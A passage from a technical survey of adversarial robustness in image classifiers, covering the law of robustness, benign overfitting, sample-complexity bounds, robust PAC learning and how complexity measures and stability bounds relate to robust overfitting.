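apart from a small term of order 1/√d. With d = 784, the square root is 0.036 at p = n and reaches 1 at p = nd. A classifier that fits noisy labels and keeps its boundary far from typical inputs therefore needs on the order of nd parameters, as in regression.

Average distance to the decision boundary reflects adversarial risk more closely than a Lipschitz constant does, but it can still be misleading. If half of the inputs lie 0.02 from the boundary and half lie 1.0 from it, the average distance S is 0.51, yet an attack of length 0.05 can change half of the predictions.

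Classes with continuous parameters need a further restriction. The scores 0.005·tanh(x) and −0.005·tanh(x) have almost the same parameter but give opposite predictions at every input except zero. Von Berg and colleagues therefore use a different measure for these classes, the average size of the score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. The result for continuous classes is weaker because this ratio is never larger than S, so an upper limit on it doesn't limit S. But computers store weights with finite precision, so the finite theorem can cover real networks if we count each 32-bit weight as about 22 units of p.

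Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, both stability measures and test accuracy rose with width. The widest network had about 36 million weights, well above n = 50,000 but below nd ≈ 154 million. The researchers estimated distances by searching for attacks, so the true distances may be smaller.

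### Robust overfitting in smooth models

A smooth fit to noisy labels still leaves a robust generalisation gap. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove this for squared error. If a function has Lipschitz constant L and ordinary training loss Rₙ, an ℓ2 attack of size ε can raise its training loss to at most (√Rₙ + Lε)². Its adversarial risk is at least v, because even its ordinary risk is. Therefore

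robust generalisation gap ≥ v − (√Rₙ + Lε)²

With v = 0.19, Rₙ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.085 for L = 1 and 0.011 for L = 2. For L = 3, the formula gives no guarantee. The smoother function has the larger guaranteed gap because it resists attacks on the training set, including at mislabeled examples. The smoother function may still have a lower adversarial risk than a steeper one.

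More and colleagues combine this inequality with a bound on the complexity of all functions with Lipschitz constant L. They conclude that L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d). They credit *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) with the same rate for ordinary loss and arbitrary bounded inputs. For MNIST, n^(1/d) is 1.014, so the bound hardly restricts L. When they consider only functions with small loss, the bound also depends on the attack budget. Both results connect sensitivity to robust generalisation but leave out model size, because their function class doesn't limit the number of parameters.

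### Many parameters and a small norm

Extra parameters can reduce the norm of a model that fits the same number of labels. Suppose we fit random labels of ±1 exactly on 100 Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1, using the linear function of smallest ℓ2 norm. The weight vector typically has norm 35 with 110 coordinates, 14 with 200, and 10.5 with 1,000. The norm falls because extra coordinates allow more exact solutions, including some with smaller weights.

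However, the norm never falls much below 10. A linear model has one parameter per coordinate, so p = d and √(nd/p) = √n for every d. A Lipschitz constant near 1 requires a nonlinear model with around nd parameters, such as the one that places a bump at each training input.

The norm bounds and the law of robustness are therefore compatible. A small norm limits sensitivity, and a function with a small norm may need many parameters to fit noisy data. Bubeck and Sellke's version for deep networks accounts for both norm and parameter count by replacing p with p·log B, where B limits the product of the layers' spectral norms. If that product is a million, the bound on L weakens by less than a factor of four, while a typical norm-based generalisation bound is multiplied by a million.

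Neither kind of result implies that adding parameters is enough for robustness. The law gives a minimum size for a smooth fit, but training a model of that size may still produce a steep function. The law still applies when a large network is compressed to s non-zero weights, with s replacing p up to a logarithmic factor.

### Accurate on clean data but fragile

Hao and Zhang (2024) show in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that a model with many parameters can fail to be robust. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts well on new data. Hao and Zhang prove that in linear regression, even when the true function is robust, the smallest-norm exact fit can approach the best possible clean error while its error under any fixed ℓ2 attack budget grows without limit.

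For example, suppose the label equals one strong feature with variance 1, plus noise with variance 0.25. The inputs also have 100,000 irrelevant features, each with variance 0.0001. With 1,000 training examples, the smallest-norm exact fit gives the strong feature nearly the right weight and fits the noise with the irrelevant features, whose weights have a combined ℓ2 norm of about 5. On a new input, the contributions of the irrelevant features almost cancel out, and the expected squared error is only about 0.003 above the minimum. But an attacker can change the irrelevant features so that the resulting changes in the prediction all add up. An attack of length 0.2, about 6% of a typical input's length, can move the prediction by about 1.0, while the true function moves by at most 0.2.

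The noise causes the fragility. Without it, the smallest-norm fit is a projection of the true weights, so its norm can't exceed theirs. In this example, a ridge penalty (weight decay for linear regression) of suitable strength reduces the effect of the attack from 1.0 to 0.21 and raises the excess clean error only from 0.003 to about 0.009. The penalty is less effective when the true signal is also spread over many weak features, because it then removes signal along with noise. Hao and Zhang prove that under conditions of this kind, no ridge strength makes both the clean and adversarial errors small. They also extend the fragility result to two-layer networks in a regime where training barely changes the weights.

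Hao and Zhang present their result as disproving the conjecture, suggested by the law of robustness, that overparameterisation with benign overfitting should help robustness. The result does show that extra parameters are not always enough, but it doesn't contradict the law, since a linear model never has nd parameters, however many features we add.

### When the training set is too small

The amount of data can limit robustness regardless of the model. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two classes of Gaussian data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation b in every coordinate. The unknown vector θ has d coordinates and length √d, so its coordinates have typical size 1, and b is a small multiple of d^(1/4).

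In this model, a single training example is enough for ordinary classification. Multiplying the example by its label gives a weight vector w that is θ plus noise. With d = 10,000 and b = 6, each coordinate of w is mostly noise, but summing over all 10,000 coordinates gives a clean error rate of about 0.3%.

Under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25, the same classifier's error rate rises to about 72%. As for any linear classifier, the attack lowers every margin by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, and the noise makes that norm about five times too large. Averaging over n examples divides the noise in w by √n, so two examples reduce the error under attack to about 31% and five reduce it to below 1%. In general, Schmidt and colleagues show that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough, for ε up to 1/4.

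They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. If n is below a small constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected adversarial error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, barely better than guessing. The proof draws θ from a standard Gaussian distribution:

1. Given the training data, the best estimate of θ is some vector z. Each of its coordinates has typical size √(n/(b² + n)), which is small when data are scarce.
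2. As far as anyone can tell from the data, new positive examples come from a Gaussian centred on z, and new negative ones from an identical Gaussian centred on −z.
3. The attacker subtracts z from every positive example and adds it to every negative one. This is within the budget if no coordinate of z exceeds ε.
4. Both classes now have the same distribution, so every classifier that depends only on the training data has an expected error of 50%.

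The attack doesn't depend on the classifier, so using a larger network or a different penalty can't prevent it. But the lower bound is weak at practical sizes. With ε = 0.25 and noise low enough for one example to give 1% clean error, the bound rules out robust learning from a single example only once d approaches a million.

The result also depends heavily on the data distribution. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any ℓ∞ attack smaller than 1, so one example is again enough, although linear classifiers without rounding need many more. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images that networks needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On a set of over 600,000 house-number photographs, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer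 training images than robust accuracy.

### Why adversarial training can fail

If a class of binary classifiers has a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way), minimising ordinary training error is a reliable way to learn. But Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that minimising adversarial training error can fail even when the VC dimension is 1.

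The following example simplifies their construction and uses 300 images whose sets of allowed perturbations do not overlap. Every classifier in the class labels all the clean images correctly but mislabels one perturbed version of each of 100 images. No two classifiers mislabel the same perturbed image. The VC dimension is at most 1, because labelling two points in all four ways would require at least two classifiers to mislabel the same point.

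Now suppose that the data comes from only 200 of the images, that one classifier is robust on all 200, and that the learner has seen 100 of them. Many classifiers have no adversarial error on those 100, and the learner can't tell which one is robust on the rest. A typical choice makes its 100 mistakes among the 200 images the learner hasn't seen. Only half of those images occur in the data, so it fails on about 50 of the 200 relevant images, an adversarial risk of 25%. The full construction includes a larger version of this problem for every sample size, so more data doesn't help.

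This argument rules out every learner that must output a classifier from the class (a proper learner). An improper learner can combine several classifiers. In the example, a majority vote of any three different classifiers is perfectly robust, because at most one of them misclassifies any given perturbed image. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro's learner uses boosting, which trains classifiers in sequence, giving more weight to examples that earlier ones got wrong, and then takes a vote. It succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and any set of allowed perturbations.

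The guarantee required many examples and a lot of computation. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of examples grew with V times the dual VC dimension V*, which measures how many patterns of agreement and disagreement the classifiers can show at single inputs. V* can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, so for V = 10 the product can be 20,470. The learner also minimised adversarial training error on the order of n^V times.

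### The 2026 results

Two papers, from August and September 2026, show that robust learning does not require exponentially many training examples. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains classifiers on random resamples of the training set and takes a majority vote. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the vote's adversarial risk is at most proportional to *V*/*n*, apart from a term for the confidence level. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, obtain the same rate by keeping each training example with probability ½. They also obtain the best possible rate when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. In that case, coming within *a* of the best adversarial risk takes a number of examples proportional to *V*/*a*², the same as for ordinary learning.

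Voting helps because the attacker needs one perturbation that fools at least half of the classifiers at once. In their proof for the perfectly robust case, Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out each training example in turn and count the number q that an attacker could then make the vote misclassify. They fix one successful perturbation for each of these q examples. At least half of the classifiers trained without an example misclassify its perturbation, while all those trained with the example classify it correctly. A classifier that makes r of these mistakes must therefore have been trained on a subset that omits the r corresponding examples, and only a fraction 2^(−r) of all subsets do so. If q were greater than 60V, where V is the VC dimension of the class, some pattern with many mistakes would have to occur more often than this fraction allows, because the class can produce relatively few patterns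 of mistakes. So q is at most 60V.

These results are consistent with the Gaussian lower bound. Linear classifiers through the origin in 10,000 dimensions have V = 10,000, so guaranteeing 1% error for every distribution requires on the order of a million examples, with or without an attack. Schmidt and colleagues compared robust learning with ordinary learning on a distribution where ordinary learning is unusually easy.

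The new learners, in the form the theorems cover, are impractical for deep networks. They need a procedure that actually minimises adversarial training error, which adversarial training does only approximately. They also need on the order of V* classifiers. V* equals V for linear classifiers and is polynomial in V for some networks, which could still mean training millions of networks. Montasser proves that for some classes, any learner that relies on such a minimisation procedure must call it V* times, however much data it has.

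The guarantee also needs a lot of data. With q at most 60V, it needs 6,000 examples per unit of VC dimension to guarantee an expected adversarial risk of 1%. Bubeck and Sellke cite a result by Gao and colleagues that a class able to fit any labels robustly on n well-separated inputs has a VC dimension of at least order nd. For such a class, V/n is at least order d, so the guarantee is vacuous for the large models that the law of robustness requires.

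A vote among a few adversarially trained networks would be computationally feasible, and the networks could train in parallel, but the theorems' guarantee would not apply to it. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether such a vote would reduce robust overfitting. They suggest that voting may be a form of overparameterisation, since it combines many models instead of enlarging one, but they do not prove that the two are equivalent.

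## Do complexity measures predict robustness in trained networks?

Most complexity measures predict a trained network's robust generalisation gap poorly, and some correlate with it in the opposite direction from what theory suggests. Norm-based bounds also do not account for training time, which has a large effect on the gap. Bounds based on algorithmic stability include training time, but the evidence for their explanation is mixed.

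### What a fair test requires

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, tests only whether a measure ranks networks correctly. A pair of networks agrees if the one with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and τ is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. If 70% of pairs agree and 30% disagree, τ is 0.4.

Pooling very different networks can give a misleading τ. Suppose three small networks have norm measures of 60, 70 and 80 and gaps of 25, 35 and 45 points, while three large networks have measures of 150, 160 and 170 and gaps of 10, 20 and 30. Among networks of the same size τ is 1, but over all six it is −0.07. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when we combine the groups. A fair test therefore needs many networks, and the correlation should persist when researchers hold each training choice fixed in turn.

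Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, using 1,344 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied eight choices: architecture, training method, number of attack steps, optimiser, batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. The training methods were ordinary training, standard adversarial training, TRADES and the related method MART. Under ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, the robust generalisation gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks resisted every attack on the training set, but none exceeded about 65% robust accuracy on the test set.

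Kim and colleagues first followed Jiang and colleagues' study of ordinary generalisation, changing one choice at a time while keeping the other seven constant. The correlations varied widely between groups. Some of this spread is unavoidable because some groups contain only two networks, such as those that differ only in using one attack step or ten, and τ for two networks can only be 1 or −1. They therefore also fixed one choice and let the others vary, so that each correlation covered hundreds of networks.

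### Which measures correlated with the gap

The table shows τ for some of the measures, all calculated on the training set. The third column covers only networks whose average cross-entropy on attacked training images was at most 1.5, which excludes those with little robustness. The fourth compares only networks whose adversarial training losses were in the same 0.1-wide range. The last column gives the correlation with robust test accuracy instead of with the gap.

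| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, robust networks | Gap, similar training loss | Robust test accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Average margin under attack | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
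| Estimated local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| Sharpness | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| Norm of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 | −0.17 |

The product of Frobenius norms predicted the gap better when the architecture was the same, with an average τ of 0.37, because its typical range differs so much between architectures that pooling them hides the trend. The product of spectral norms did not correlate strongly with the gap under any condition. Neither result fully tests the norm bounds, because Kim and colleagues did not divide the products by the margin. The most successful norm measure was the path norm, which is computed by squaring every weight, feeding in an input of all ones and adding up the outputs.

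Norm bounds get smaller as the margin grows, yet networks with larger average margins on attacked training images had much larger robust generalization gaps. Much of this follows almost directly from how the gap is defined, because a large average margin usually means a low robust training error, which widens the gap. The same networks also tended to have higher robust test accuracy, so a large margin is not necessarily bad. But Kim and colleagues argue that increasing it beyond a certain point does harm, since high robust test accuracy occurred at adversarial training losses between 0.5 and 1.0, not near zero. They also tried the 10th percentile of the margins, which is closer to what the bounds use. Across all networks, smaller values went with larger gaps, as theory predicts (τ = 0.35), but this correlation vanished among robust networks.

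Less sensitive networks also had larger gaps between training and test performance overall. Ordinary networks probably account for much of this, because they are very sensitive but have gaps close to zero. Among robust networks, the estimated Lipschitz constant was unrelated to the gap. But less sensitive networks were more accurate under attack, as we'd expect if sensitivity governs how much harm an attack does and not the size of the gap.

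Sharpness is how much the loss rises under the worst-case small change to the weights. Among robust networks trained without early stopping, the sharper ones had smaller gaps, although many researchers expect flat solutions to generalise better. One measure in this family did correlate with the gap in the expected direction (τ = 0.59). It is the inverse of the largest random noise that can be added to the weights before the network's error on attacked training images rises noticeably. However, ordinary networks already misclassify nearly all of those images, so noise can hardly raise their error and they count as extremely flat. Among robust networks alone, τ fell to 0.26.

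Among networks with similar adversarial training losses, the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input was the most consistent predictor of the gap, and larger gradients went with smaller gaps. Confident predictions shrink the loss gradient, so a small gradient may be a symptom of overfitting. The correlation therefore doesn't imply that training should enlarge the gradient.

Other correlations held only for certain training methods. One example is boundary thickness, which measures how gradually a network's confidence shifts from one class to another between an image and an attacked copy. The original study covered only standard adversarial training, and Kim and colleagues also found that thicker boundaries went with smaller gaps in networks trained that way. Across all training methods, however, the correlation was near zero (τ = −0.02).

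Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on more than 100 models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Average margins and the input gradient still predicted the gap on all three datasets. The path norm did not predict it when they pooled architectures, where τ was 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100. When they compared only models with the same architecture, τ rose to 0.24 and 0.55.

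The gap is also easier to predict than adversarial risk, which matters more in practice. In linear regressions on the robust networks, adversarial training loss and one other measure explained 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap. Similar regressions explained at most 48% of the variation in robust test accuracy.

### Networks trained on random labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test of complexity measures in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's training images with random ones, so nothing a network learned about the labels could apply to new images. They then trained wide residual networks against ten-step attacks with ε = 8/255.

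Standard adversarial training failed to converge on random labels, but TRADES fitted them almost perfectly. Optimisation rather than capacity explains the difference. TRADES starts by fitting the clean images, whereas the gradients of standard adversarial training change abruptly as the weights move. When Dong and colleagues began with the clean loss and shifted gradually to the adversarial loss, standard adversarial training also converged.

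The table shows their results for TRADES.

| Labels | Regularisation | Robust training accuracy (%) | Robust test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | None | 99.65 | 37.47 | 62.18 |
| True | Augmentation and weight decay | 97.28 | 49.16 | 48.12 |
| Random | None | 99.55 | 0.15 | 99.40 |
| Random | Augmentation and weight decay | 69.62 | 0.24 | 69.38 |

With random labels, robust test accuracy is far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the attacker can overturn nearly every correct guess. Dong and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation does not significantly affect a network's ability to memorise attacked images. That seems too strong, since augmentation and weight decay together cut robust training accuracy on random labels by 30 points.

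They then compared four complexity measures across several networks. Three failed because networks trained on random labels could come out as less complex than networks trained on true labels, despite having much larger gaps. These three measures were the product of spectral norms divided by the margin, the sum of the weights' ℓ1 norms divided by the margin, and the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. The fourth, the flatness of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights, was more reliable. Together with the weak correlations that Kim and colleagues found, this suggests that flatness may help to detect outright memorisation but is much less useful for ranking networks that have learned from true labels.

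The result rules out useful guarantees from any bound on the robust generalisation gap that depends only on the number of examples, the size of the inputs and one of the three failed measures. Such a bound must cover the unregularised network trained on random labels, so it must be at least 0.99 there. Any network trained on true labels that has a higher complexity score then gets a bound at least as large, even if its actual gap is 48 points, and better constants cannot fix this.

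The theorems remain valid, because a bound of 0.99 is still correct. The argument doesn't apply to bounds that use more information about the data, such as PAC-Bayes bounds whose starting distribution comes from part of the training set. A small product of spectral norms also still limits how far an attack can move a network's scores, whatever labels the network learned.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that robust test error rose while training loss was still falling. This robust overfitting usually begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data), cutting the learning rate after 100 and 150. The table compares the epoch with the highest robust test accuracy with the last epoch. AutoAttack combines several attacks into a stronger one.

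| Training method | Clean accuracy, best → final (%) | PGD accuracy, best → final (%) | AutoAttack accuracy, best → final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.75 → 84.82 | 52.64 → 44.92 | 47.74 → 41.84 |
| With label smoothing | 82.68 → 85.16 | 53.70 → 48.90 | 49.02 → 44.39 |
| With temporal ensembling | 82.35 → 82.79 | 55.79 → 54.83 | 50.59 → 49.62 |

Standard adversarial training lost nearly eight points of robust accuracy under PGD while clean accuracy rose by one point, so a researcher who monitored only clean accuracy would miss the drop. The best figures are slightly too high because Dong and colleagues used the test set to choose the best epoch.

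They attribute robust overfitting to labels that are too certain. Some images lie close to the boundary between classes, and a network can classify every perturbed version of such an image with full confidence only by memorising it. As evidence, they found no robust overfitting at small attack budgets. Two networks trained from different random starting weights also largely agreed on which training images were hardest under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Temporal ensembling, which penalises predictions that differ from a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image, discourages late jumps in confidence. It reduced the loss of robust accuracy to about one point.

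A bound that holds for every network in a class can easily miss this effect. If the class contains the networks from epochs 100 and 200, both get the same bound on the gap. Recalculating the bound with the weight norms and margin at each epoch lets it change during training, but only when those quantities change, so two runs that reach the same norms and margin after 50 and 200 epochs would still get the same bound.

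### Stability and the sign function

Stability bounds analyse the training procedure instead of a class of networks. Training is uniformly stable with constant ρ if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on any example by at most ρ. A training example and a fresh example come from the same distribution and differ only in whether training used them, so swapping one for the other changes the expected loss by at most ρ. The expected generalisation gap is therefore also at most ρ.

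Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, give a simple bound of this kind for convex losses and a group of computers that train together. For a single computer with n examples, step size η and T training steps, it becomes

expected robust generalisation gap ≤ 2LηT(L′ε + L/n)

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the weights, and L′ limits how quickly the loss's gradient with respect to the weights changes as the input changes. With L = L′ = 1, η = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.2 after 100 steps and 0.4 after 200. Almost all of the bound comes from the ε term, which more data does not reduce. In experiments with logistic regression, the gap grew with the attack budget and the number of steps.

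Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, drop the convexity assumption and ask how the choice of attack affects stability. Suppose that two training runs differ in one example. Their weights soon differ slightly, so the attack produces different perturbations for the same image, and the next updates push the weights further apart. The expansiveness q of an attack measures this effect. It is the largest ratio of change in the attacked image to change in the weights, over all weight changes larger than some threshold. The bound on the expected distance between the two runs' final weights is proportional to

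(1/n) · Σ (2 + kq)ᵗ, summed over t from 0 to T

where k depends on the smoothness of the loss.

Tian and Mao trace robust overfitting to the sign function in PGD. At each step, PGD moves every pixel value by a fixed amount, often 2/255, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. If a tiny change in the weights moves the gradient at one pixel from 0.001 to −0.001, the step there switches from +2/255 to −2/255. The ratio of the change in the step to the change in the weights has no upper limit as the weight change shrinks, so the definition of expansiveness needs a threshold. For smoother attacks, the bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n at a fixed number of steps. When sign-based PGD is also used to measure the loss, the bound instead approaches a constant that grows with ε√d.

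That constant may come from the proof technique. Tian and Mao bound the change in loss by how far the attacked image moves, but the loss under the exact worst attack can change smoothly even when the attacked image jumps. In a linear classifier, for example, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of a pixel flips when its weight changes sign, but the margin under attack depends on the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which changes continuously. The bound on the weights is also very large for real training runs. Each term in the sum is at least twice the one before, so the sum exceeds 10³⁰ after 100 steps, and 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 take about 78,000 steps. The case for the sign function therefore rests on experiments.

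Tian and Mao replaced the sign of each gradient value g with tanh(γg), a smooth function that approaches the sign as γ grows. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, smaller values of γ gave smaller generalisation gaps with and without attacks. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting appeared at γ = 100,000 but not at γ = 10. Using the raw gradient also kept the gap small. But networks trained with the smoother attacks remained vulnerable to sign-based PGD, even on their own training images, so the small gap did not mean low adversarial risk.

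Smoothing the sign function also weakens the attack, which could explain the smaller gaps without expansiveness. Tian and Mao kept the number of steps at ten and the step size on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. If the gradient at a pixel is 0.001 and γ = 10, ten steps move that pixel by about 0.2/255, a fortieth of the budget. Dong and colleagues had already found that robust overfitting disappears at small budgets.

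Another experiment partly avoids this problem. It used attacks that step in the steepest direction under different ℓp norms, which the sign function gives at p = ∞, and adjusted the step sizes so that the balls of possible steps had equal volume. Gaps tended to grow with p, as Tian and Mao predicted, and exceeded 30 points for nearly all p from 1.3 up. But test error also rose late in training at p = 2, where their lower bound on how abruptly the step can change is about 55 times smaller than at p = ∞.

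The sign function alone also cannot determine how severe robust overfitting is. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, TRADES also used sign-based PGD, but its robust accuracy fell by 2.8 points on average, compared with 7.7 for standard adversarial training. Temporal ensembling nearly eliminated the fall without changing the attack.
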